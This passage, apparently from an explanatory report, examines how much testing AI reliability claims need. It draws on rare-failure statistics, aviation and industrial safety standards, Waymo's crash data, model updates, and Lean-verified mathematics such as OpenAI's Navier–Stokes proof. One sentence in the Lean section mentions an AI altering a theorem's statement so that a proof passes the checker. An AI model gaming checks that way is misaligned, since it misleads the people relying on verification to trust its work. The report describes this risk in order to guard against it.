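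Whatever the cause, the new curve makes high reliability harder to reach. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 320 minutes, METR's January figure for Claude Opus 4.5, the two curves give these horizons:

| Success rate | Constant failure rate | Weibull curve with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 320 minutes | 320 minutes |
| 80% | 103 minutes | 48 minutes |
| 90% | 49 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 99% | 4.6 minutes | 17 seconds |

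On tasks longer than the 50% horizon, the Weibull curve predicts a higher chance of success than the constant rate does. For a 640-minute task, the Weibull curve predicts 35% and the constant rate predicts 25%.

The last row of the table is the least certain. METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, and Ord reports that it puts the 99% horizon about 20 times higher. He slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, but says the data are insufficient to choose between them. He considers 99% reliability necessary for much useful work, so this is the estimate many employers would most need.

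METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would be sensitive to faulty tasks. Three unsolvable tasks among METR's 228 would keep a flawless agent below 99% overall. METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at about the same rate as the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have followed similar trends. Hamilton's results also suggest this, since *k* changed little as models improved.

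Even if the 99% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon, it would take years to reach the length that the 50% horizon has today. If it is 1/69 of the 50% horizon, it has to double about six times, which would take a little over two years at the doubling time of 131 days that METR estimated for models released since 2023. With *k* at 0.6, it has to double about ten times, which would take more than three and a half years. These are extrapolations from curves that nobody has tested at 99%, but they show why a long 50% horizon is weak evidence that an agent is ready to work alone.

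### What Astra's scores leave open

METR had published no time horizon for Astra by early October 2026. Two other estimates cover only problems that the model has to answer without first writing out its reasoning, or "chain of thought" (CoT). *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a forum analysis, puts Astra's 50% horizon on these problems between eight minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solves nearly every problem it was tested on. The analysis also cites an estimate of 30 minutes by the UK's AI Security Institute, based only on mathematics. In normal use Astra can reason at length and use tools, so neither estimate is much of a guide to how long a job it could complete.

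Astra's published scores on office work show very little about how consistently it can complete the same task. If its 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 is an average success rate, it could be expected to complete anywhere from 20% to 73% of those tasks five times out of five. For AutomationBench, where it scored 41.4%, the range is about 1% to 41%. OpenAI could narrow both ranges by running each task five times and publishing how often Astra succeeded on each one.

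## Working out how much testing a reliability claim needs

Five runs of each task can expose an erratic agent but are too few to show that failures are rare. Supporting that claim requires enough trials that a system with too high a failure rate would almost certainly fail at least once.

Suppose a developer claims that its system fails on less than a share *p* of its tasks. If the true failure rate were exactly *p* and the trials were independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants this chance to be 5% or less:

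(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, *n* is roughly 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. A claim of 99% reliability needs 299 successes in a row, and a claim of 99.9% needs 2,995. A claim of less than one failure in a billion hours needs about three billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years on a single machine.

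Testers describe such a result as "95% confidence", meaning that a system with a failure rate of *p* or worse would pass the test at most 5% of the time. The probability that the claim is true also depends on what the tester knew beforehand, so it may not be 95%.

If the tester allows one failure, the chance of either no failures or exactly one has to be 5% or less:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

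This raises the number of trials by more than half:

| Claim | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% reliability | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% reliability | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| Less than one failure per billion hours | 3.0 billion hours | 4.7 billion hours | 6.3 billion hours |

Before starting, the tester has to decide how many failures to allow. Suppose she plans 299 trials, sees one failure, and extends the test to 473 to try to pass under the second column. A system that fails exactly 1% of the time would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

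Good systems can also fail the test. A system that is 99.5% reliable fails half as often as a 99% claim allows, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure. A developer who wants to be fairly sure of passing needs a system much more reliable than the claim requires, or a longer test that allows some failures.

Most AI benchmarks are too small for claims of this kind. Astra failed one of the 41 private problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 11% on problems of that sort. Even if an agent solved all 228 of METR's tasks, the result would support a claim of only 98.7% reliability, short of 99%.

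### Targets in aviation and industry

Engineers who build safety-critical systems often work to much stricter targets. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the best-known one, which is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation in a civil airliner. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. One processor for urban trains had a target a thousand times stricter than the airliner's.

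IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has four levels. It sets one limit for functions that act only when needed, such as an emergency shutdown, and another for functions that work continuously. The rule of three shows how much failure-free testing each limit would take:

| Level | Dangerous failures, on demand | Failure-free demands | Dangerous failures, continuous use | Failure-free hours |
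|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1 in 10 | 29 | Under 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 |
| 2 | Under 1 in 100 | 299 | Under 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million |
| 3 | Under 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | Under 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million |
| 4 | Under 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | Under 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million |

A tester could reach every figure in the third column with enough money, but one machine would need 34 years of testing to reach even level 1 in continuous use. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard highly recommends statistical testing of software at level 4, while recognising that such testing can hardly demonstrate the highest levels of reliability.

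Regulators have mostly dealt with this by asking for good practice instead of a measured failure rate. The airliner target of one in a billion explicitly excludes software faults. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini looked back at DO-178B, the aviation software standard of the time, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They had described it as requiring a very low failure probability, stating that nobody could prove it, and accepting some other, insufficient method. Some readers called this a caricature. Littlewood and Strigini also found that users of IEC 61508 still did not agree on how reliable a system must be if its developers followed the recommended practices.

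### Why testing cannot reach one failure in a billion hours

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, calculates how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, but a single failure would still give a very imprecise estimate of the failure rate.

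Testing would still take far too long if developers fixed each fault as it appeared and projected the improvement forward. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six experimental programs. In one, removing six faults had cut the failure rate from 98% of inputs to 0.08%. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take 340,000 years. For the other five, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

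The projection fails because testing tends to find the faults that cause the most failures first. The rest cause failures less often, so they take longer to find. In a command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, testing for almost 12 times as long raised the average time to the next failure less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

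Littlewood and Strigini also ask what a clean record should lead someone to expect. If an observer starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate and sees it run for *t₀* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure, but only a 9% chance of running another 10,000. Someone who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, and has no other evidence, has to observe a billion failure-free hours first.

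These results apply to systems that have to run in real time. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that very high reliability can be measured when a system receives inputs rarely and a tester can run them quickly. If a system received one input a day and each took a tenth of a second to test, their 1.14 million years of testing would shrink to 16 months. Language models are closer to this case than flight controls are, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. Testing three million short questions, enough for a claim of one failure in a million, would be expensive but possible.

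Someone would then have to mark three million answers. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point in 2011, writing that once faster computers make the tests easy to run, the main doubt is whether the program that marks them is trustworthy. If the marking program cannot recognise a certain kind of error, running more trials won't reveal it.

### How many miles a driverless car would need

Testing of driverless cars is the best-documented attempt to meet a demanding reliability target by gathering experience. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) applied the zero-failure formula to the American road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

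The fleet would need to drive more miles once deaths occur. To estimate a death rate similar to that of human drivers to within 20%, it would need 8.8 billion miles. To have an 80% chance of proving that it was 20% safer than human drivers, it would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same 100 cars. Injuries are more common than deaths, so the same comparison for injuries would take 161 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

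Larger improvements take far fewer miles to show. By their formula, a fleet that halved the death rate would need about 1.1 billion miles to show it, a tenth of the distance needed to show a 20% reduction.

### What Waymo has shown

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its published results compare those miles with the crash rates of human drivers in the same areas:

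| Crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |

The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's researchers. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano and colleagues (2025) analyzed Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles and divided crashes into 11 types. They found no type in which Waymo's cars did significantly worse than human drivers. This was the first study of driverless cars to draw statistical conclusions about more serious crashes.

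The design accounts for several possible sources of bias in this comparison. The human figures come from police records in the counties where Waymo operates, exclude freeways, and give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. Waymo's figures include every crash with the relevant outcome, whoever was at fault. Both rates count crashed vehicles per mile, not collisions per mile. A collision between two human drivers involves two vehicles from the human population, while a collision between a Waymo taxi and a human driver usually involves only one from Waymo's. Counting each human collision once would therefore make Waymo look worse than it is.

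People do not report all their crashes to police, so Waymo raises the injury-crash figure for human drivers to allow for the estimated 32% that go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo does not correct the figures for serious injuries and airbag deployments, which probably favours the human drivers.

The 95% reduction implies about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. With so few events, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%. For some kinds of crash, there is not yet enough data to establish an improvement. Waymo's cars had nine head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, compared with 13 expected for human drivers, and the difference is not statistically significant.

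Waymo says deaths are still too rare to measure separately and includes them in its count of serious crashes. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles needed. The national rate includes freeways and country roads, so it is only a rough guide to the city streets where Waymo drives.

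The comparison is with all human drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. That is the right comparison for judging Waymo's effect on road safety today, but replacing a sober, attentive driver would bring a smaller benefit. Waymo says nobody has the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers. Its cars can also ask remote staff for information in unusual situations, so the record reflects both the cars and the staff.

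Waymo's record only partly answers Kalra and Paddock's argument. It provides strong evidence about injuries, where they thought driving could establish an improvement if it was large enough. But Waymo gathered most of this evidence while carrying paying passengers, after it had decided on other grounds that the cars were safe enough.

### When the trials are not independent

The zero-failure formula is valid only for independent trials, but an AI model often fails in the same way on similar tasks. Suppose a tester runs 60 tasks five times each and sees 300 successes. If the model always does the same thing on the same task, the tester has only 60 independent results, which support a claim of 95% reliability rather than the 99% that 300 independent results would support.

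Rewording a task helps only if the new wording can change the outcome. If a model has learned a tax rule incorrectly, it may get every question about that rule wrong, however the question is phrased. A test that omits the rule will miss all of those failures, so a tester needs to count the different kinds of task as well as the runs.

Failures also come in groups once a system is in use. A model that misreads an accounting rule can make the same mistake for every customer on the same day, whereas a human accountant's misreading affects only her own clients. A system with a low average failure rate may therefore still carry a small chance of a very large loss.

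### When the test differs from use

A test measures reliability only for the mix of tasks it contains, even if it includes a large number of independent trials. Suppose a model fails on one routine question in 10,000 and one difficult question in 50. If 1% of the test questions are difficult, its overall failure rate is 3 in 10,000. If 20% of customers' questions are difficult, the rate rises to 41 in 10,000, although the model hasn't changed.

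Littlewood and Strigini warned that the reliability of ordinary software can vary greatly from one site to another, and they knew of no way to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. The problem is worse for general-purpose models because people keep finding new uses for them, and some users deliberately search for inputs that make them fail. A random sample of last month's questions therefore does not represent the attacks a model will face next month.

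### When the system changes

A record of running without failure applies only to the version that produced it. Even a repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair could make a system. The only way they saw to gain confidence in a repair was to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure.

AI providers often change their models after release. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, examine how this affects users. Update opacity occurs when even expert users cannot tell why a new version gives a different output for the same input. Users learn over months when to trust a system and where it is weak. If the provider then changes it without telling them, they may keep relying on what they learned about the old version.

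Frequent updates can make a strong reliability claim impossible to support. Suppose a firm gives a model 50 independent tasks a day and checks every result. It would need 60 days without a failure to support a claim of 99.9%. If the provider updates the model every 30 days, the firm never has more than 1,500 results from one version, which is enough for a claim of 99.8%. If it discards the old results after each update, it will never reach its target. If it pools them with the new ones, it has to assume that the updates made no difference to reliability.

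Waymo pools its miles across software versions. It argues that dividing them would leave too few crashes in each group for reliable statistics, and that the most recent miles make up a growing share. The total is reasonable evidence about the company's effect on road safety, but weaker evidence about its latest software, because it covers a series of systems. Waymo assesses each release separately before using it. The company may soon be able to divide the record more finely. Waymo (2026) had reported 220 million miles by the end of March, so the fleet drove about 50 million in the following three months. Human drivers would have had around ten serious crashes over that distance, enough to detect a large reduction but not a small one.

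The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment when a provider makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, meaning an unplanned change that affects its compliance or intended purpose. Ferrario and Hatherley consider this standard too coarse, because retraining can alter a model's behaviour without counting as substantial. They also do not want providers to announce every change, because users would stop reading the notices. They propose that providers set thresholds in advance and tell the people affected whenever a change exceeds one. A firm that buys access to a model can also insist on a fixed version and repeat its own tests before moving to the next one.

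### Three ways to manage with fewer trials

Developers can limit what the system does. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers of AI agents borrow a practice from automotive safety. They would define the conditions in which the system may operate, detect when it leaves them, and have it switch to a safe fallback. Waymo's cars, for example, keep to mapped city roads (Quartz, 2026). A company could similarly restrict an agent to invoices from 20 regular suppliers and test it on real examples.

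A narrower domain is easier to test under realistic conditions, but a claim of 99.9% reliability still needs 2,995 trials without a failure. Narrowing the domain reduces that number only if it also makes failures less harmful, so that the company can accept a higher failure rate. The part of the system that detects unfamiliar invoices needs testing too. A good record in such a narrow domain is also weak evidence of AGI.

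Another reply is that nobody starts from complete ignorance. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor whose paper revisits Kalra and Paddock's problem argues that no company would build a driverless car without taking many precautions first. A more realistic question is how much test-driving adds to the confidence that those precautions already justify.

Suppose, to simplify, that a system either practically never fails or fails 1% of the time, and the tester wants the probability of the bad case to be below 5%. If she starts with both cases equally likely, she needs 293 trials without a failure. If good engineering evidence has already made her 90% sure of the good case, she needs only 75.

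The saving is justified only if the evidence for the 90% is sound. Littlewood and Strigini found that a developer's past success justifies less confidence than people expect. If a method has produced *n* successful systems out of *n*, and the observer began with no opinion about it, the probability that the next system will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that is 92%, which would be useful for a claim of 99% reliability but far too low for a claim of one failure in a billion hours. The formula also assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, while AI companies advertise each new model as very different from the last.

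A tester can also get more information from each trial. Erik Jones and colleagues, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), estimate how likely each question is to produce a harmful answer, instead of recording only whether it did. The probability might be one in a million for one question and one in a thousand for another. The highest probabilities in a sample rise in a regular way as the sample grows, so the researchers can forecast what will happen with up to 1,000 times as many questions.

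This could warn a developer about a danger that a small test would probably miss. It works only for behaviour someone has thought to look for, and only if future questions resemble those in the sample. Like Butler and Finelli's projections, it also relies on the trend continuing beyond the data, though over a much shorter range than theirs. A forecast of harmful answers is a good reason to delay a release, but a forecast of none is weaker support for claiming an extremely low failure rate.

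### Why a person can pass a driving test in under an hour

A learner driver can earn a licence after less than an hour on the road with an examiner. Americans have about one reported crash for every 526,000 miles they drive, so a clean drive of 10 or 15 miles provides almost no direct evidence about a learner's crash rate. Applying the sample-size formula to people in the same way would require far more driving than a road test could include.

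A driving examiner can rely on a short test because she already knows a great deal about human drivers. Littlewood and Strigini describe this kind of inference for engineered products, where the record of a well-known population is evidence about a new item that belongs to it. Millions of people have passed similar tests and gone on to drive for decades, and insurers know how often they crash. The learner sees and reacts much as those drivers did, recognises a child or a flood without special training, and wants to stay alive. The test only has to check that the learner has acquired the skills the others had.

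Littlewood and Strigini note that the inference can fail because the sample misrepresents the population or because the new item doesn't belong to it. The second is the main difficulty with a new kind of AI. A model that drives perfectly for an hour might still mistake a painted tunnel for a real one, and the examiner has no record of similar models from which to estimate how likely that is.

A machine can build up such a record, which can then apply to its copies too. A newly built Waymo car with the same hardware and software as the rest of the fleet may need only a brief inspection, because it is more like the other cars than any two people are like each other. The record of an old version of Astra would apply to a new version only if OpenAI could show that the relevant behaviour had stayed the same.

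## Checking the output instead of trusting the system

Someone who can check each output does not need thousands of error-free trials before using a system. If a program gives 83 and 97 as the factors of 8,051, anyone can multiply them to confirm the answer. The multiplication is the evidence, so it makes no difference who made the program or how often it is wrong. Few useful outputs are that easy to check. The nearest equivalent in research is a proof that a computer can check line by line. OpenAI published hundreds of AI-written proofs in 2026, only some with such a check.

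### How a machine-checked proof works

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. This short theorem says that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem sum_even (a b : Nat)
    (ha : a % 2 = 0) (hb : b % 2 = 0) :
    (a + b) % 2 = 0 := by
  omega
```

Everything before `:=` is the formal statement. It means that if two natural numbers, `a` and `b`, each leave no remainder when divided by 2, their sum leaves none either. The proof comes after `:=` and here is one word, `omega`, the name of a procedure that searches for proofs of simple arithmetic facts.

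Mathematicians don't have to trust `omega`, because it must produce a full proof, and a small program called the kernel then checks every step against fixed rules of logic. They do have to trust the kernel, but it is short enough for experts to examine, and they can repeat the check with independently written programs. It doesn't matter whether the proof comes from a professor or from an AI model that fails 999 times out of 1,000, because the kernel rejects the failures.

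Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, that lets an author skip a step, and an author can also add an axiom that assumes the conclusion. Both are easy to find with a search. It is harder to tell whether the formal statement says what its author meant, as this theorem shows:

```
theorem strange (n : Nat) (h : n < 0) : n = n + 1 :=
  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)
```

The kernel accepts this theorem, although no number equals itself plus one, because the theorem covers only natural numbers below zero, and there are none. In a long project, a reader could easily miss a contradiction like this among hundreds of definitions.

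GasStationManager (2026), in *Updates*, warns that people new to Lean may trust an AI-produced proof as soon as it compiles. The blogger recommends keeping the theorem statements in a separate folder and using other tools to compare the finished proofs with them. This prevents an AI from changing the statement to one it can prove. A person still has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, but that is usually far less work than reading the proof.

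### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether a smooth three-dimensional flow that obeys the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. It accepts a proof of any of four statements. Statements A and B are that a flow with no outside force always stays smooth, and C and D are that a flow can break down when a smooth force acts on it. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to establish C and D. The company says it does not intend to claim the prize.

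*Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) restates the main theorem. For every viscosity above zero, there is a smooth force, acting only within a bounded region of space and time, and a flow *u* that stays smooth until time 1, such that

u(x, 0) = 0,  sup ‖u‖_L² < ∞,  limsup ‖u‖_L∞ = ∞ as t → 1

The fluid therefore starts at rest and its energy stays bounded, but its maximum speed grows without limit as time approaches 1. The theorem does not settle the versions without a force, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that these are what most people mean by "the Navier–Stokes problem".

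About 10,000 agents running OpenAI's unreleased model found the proof in 88 hours, and Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and verify it in Lean. Cook (2026) writes in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that such work was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently. Quanta Magazine reports that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

The check does not cover the 166-page paper that OpenAI published with the code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, use a school-level theorem to show why. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They wrote a faulty proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 when *x* is 0, although the original expression equals 1. When a user asked Astra to put this argument into Lean, it returned a valid proof using the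 correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The Lean code compiled even though the written proof was still wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes files. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's derivatives using four further derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean theorem uses five and is therefore weaker. The functions are smooth, so the fifth derivative always exists and the main theorem could still hold. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound on the fluid's pressure by a different argument. When they asked Astra to look for mistranslations, it found the mismatch in the number of derivatives in less than four minutes.

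Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether a program stops, the problem on which Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem is based. That result concerns every possible text, so it does not prevent an expert from comparing one paper with one set of Lean files.

Two months after the announcement, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reported that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI told the newspaper that its models may have found two distinct proofs. On this evidence, the theorem is probably true, and OpenAI's systems can do the most difficult mathematics. The evidence about Astra is more mixed. It can find valid proofs where the text it was given has none, but a user who needs a faithful translation cannot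 assume that code that compiles is faithful to the text.

Mathematicians also want to understand the argument, which still takes human work. In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, Lei and Ren (2026) rewrote the part of OpenAI's paper that constructs the basic flow and explained its inner core more clearly. They call the result "a major advance" and claim no original contribution. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026) deals with the rapid pulses that cancel the remaining error. Rewriting an argument this way tests the written proof, which running the Lean code does not do.

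### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. About 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each group has one main result, about 216 main results lack one. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and acknowledged that some of the unformalised results might be faulty.

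OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release. The true share of faulty manuscripts could be much higher, because nobody could have read all 722 so quickly.

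Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told *Scientific American* that he expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae reports that he is mainly concerned about the results with no Lean check. News reports disagree about how far those results had been checked. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says that OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians confirmed the breakthroughs, while IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says that the group has not endorsed them. The second account fits better with the group's role, which was to advise on how to publish the work.

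Researchers may start using a result before anyone has checked it. In late November the number theorist Dongryul Kim said that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, had simplified his work. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), the proof was still unverified, and Kim did not know whether anyone understood it. If the proof contains an error, later papers that rely on it could fail too, as did the two that depended on the sign error.

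Outsiders cannot yet check one of OpenAI's claims, so anyone who accepts it is trusting the company. On 26 October, OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework used in physics and the subject of another Millennium Prize problem. Hindustan Times reports that the company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decide what to do with it.

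### Why the failures have to be counted

One valid proof of a hard theorem shows that a system can prove hard theorems, but not how often it succeeds, which also depends on how many problems it tried. In mid-2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results by an internal version of Astra, each with a Lean certificate. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, noticed that OpenAI had not said how many problems the model had failed to solve. The certificates would be the same whether the model had tried only these ten problems, a success rate of 100%, or 1,000, a success rate of 1%.

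The cost is similarly ambiguous. OpenAI said the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000, apparently for all ten, although Willison took this as the cost of each. Either way, the figure would omit whatever OpenAI spent on problems it did not solve.

OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model that produced the 722 manuscripts, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each of the 372 groups settled one problem, the success rate would be about 9%. But some groups report only partial progress, and OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough, so the real rate could be higher or lower. Sutherland wants the company to publish the unsolved problems too. That would let others see which kinds of problem the model failed to solve.

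A Lean certificate also does not show how a model found the proof. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it did not release the prompts or the computing time for each problem. Sutherland, quoted by Engadget, advises treating such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and other people can repeat the results.

A trial with a fixed list of problems gives a much clearer picture. In 2026 researchers tested an agent that checks its proofs in Lean. It solved nine of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, or 2.5%, and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences, or 9%. The Erdős problems cost a few hundred dollars each. If each attempt cost $300, the 353 attempts cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per solution.

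These were open problems, so a low success rate does not mean the agent is bad at mathematics. The failures cost users money but do little other harm, because Lean rejects false proofs before anyone relies on them. If nobody could check the work, an agent that succeeded 2.5% of the time would be useless.

Sometimes we know how many problems a system attempted but not how many it solved. First Proof is a set of ten research problems chosen by mathematicians outside OpenAI, so OpenAI could not leave out the hard ones without people noticing. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents an internal model's attempts at all ten, but acknowledges that correctness was difficult to establish without expert review.

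### Models that prove their own answers

A person can sometimes check a claim without being able to work out the answer or follow a written proof. Suppose a woman says that two brands of cola taste different, and her friend cannot tell them apart. He tosses a coin to choose one, pours it where she can't see, and asks her which it is. If the colas taste the same to her, she has an even chance of guessing right each time, and a 1 in 2²⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of guessing right 20 times in a row. This is an interactive proof, in which a *prover* convinces a *verifier* by answering questions that the verifier chooses.

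An interactive proof should have two properties:

- **Completeness.** If the claim is true, an honest prover can convince the verifier with high probability.
- **Soundness.** If the claim is false, no prover, however clever or dishonest, can convince the verifier except with a small probability.

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train language models to act as the prover. A self-proving model gives an answer and then tries to convince a verifier that its answer is right. One training method uses records of conversations that the verifier accepted. Another rewards the model whenever it convinces the verifier.

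They demonstrated the idea on the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. For 212 and 159 the answer is 53, and the model can support it with the equation

1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53

The verifier first checks that 53 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides the left side of the equation, so it must divide 53 and can't be larger than 53. A wrong answer can't pass. For example, if the model answered 1, it would need an equation of the same kind that equals 1, but the left side is always a multiple of 53.

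The verifier's soundness holds for every input, however badly the model works. The model's success rate is only an average over the inputs it is likely to receive. On some of these it may give a wrong answer, or a right answer that it cannot prove, and the user then learns from the failed check that the output must be handled differently. The method therefore reveals errors that would otherwise stay hidden, as a criterion based on foreseeable errors requires.

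Automatic checking works only where someone can write a verifier. Programmers can write one for common divisors, and Lean's kernel checks proofs in formal mathematics. Nobody has written one that decides whether a legal strategy is wise or a patient's diagnosis is right. Much of the work covered by OpenAI's charter is of this kind, and people have to be paid to check it.

### When a check is worth its price

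A check pays for itself if

error rate × catch rate × loss > price of the check

The catch rate is the share of errors that the check finds, and the loss is what an undetected error costs. Suppose a check costs $60 and finds 90% of errors, and each undetected error costs $2,000. If 5% of outputs are wrong, a check saves an average of $90 and is worth buying. If 1% are wrong, it saves only $18. The break-even error rate is 60 / (0.9 × 2,000), or 3.3%. Changing the assumptions can move it a long way:

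| Assumptions | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|
| $60 check, 90% catch rate, $2,000 loss | 3.3% |
| The catch rate falls to 50% | 6% |
| The check also rejects 5% of good outputs, at $200 each | 3.9% |
| An automatic check costs $1 | 0.06% |
| An undetected error costs $200,000 | 0.03% |

A more accurate system can let more mistakes reach customers. At a 5% error rate, the firm checks everything and catches all but five of the 50 errors in every 1,000 outputs. If a new model cuts the rate to 3%, checking costs more than it saves, so the firm stops. It saves money overall but lets all 30 errors through. That may be reasonable when the firm bears the whole loss, but not when its customers bear most of it.

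The firm could do better by checking only the outputs that the system marks as doubtful. Suppose 1% of all outputs are wrong, and the system marks 10% of outputs as doubtful, including 80% of the wrong ones. Then 8% of the marked outputs are wrong, well above the break-even rate, compared with about 0.2% of the rest. This works only if the system scores well on discrimination, as Princeton's reliability tests measure it.

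*Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a risk that the formula leaves out, though its framework is conceptual and includes no data. A developer may approve an agent's design once and never reread it, while other agents write code and tests based on it. By the time someone finds a mistake in the design, it may have spread through the whole program.

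Checking is hardest when only a few people are qualified to do it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave research questions from two unpublished papers to agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and researchers may be harsh judges of someone else's answer to their own question. Still, they knew the questions better than almost anyone. A less expert reader might have accepted the results because the code worked and the paper was finished.

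### Proving that a whole system is safe

Checking outputs one at a time is too slow for a system that acts thousands of times an hour. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes proving in advance that a system's actions will stay within acceptable limits. In this approach, a *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and others can inspect that proof.

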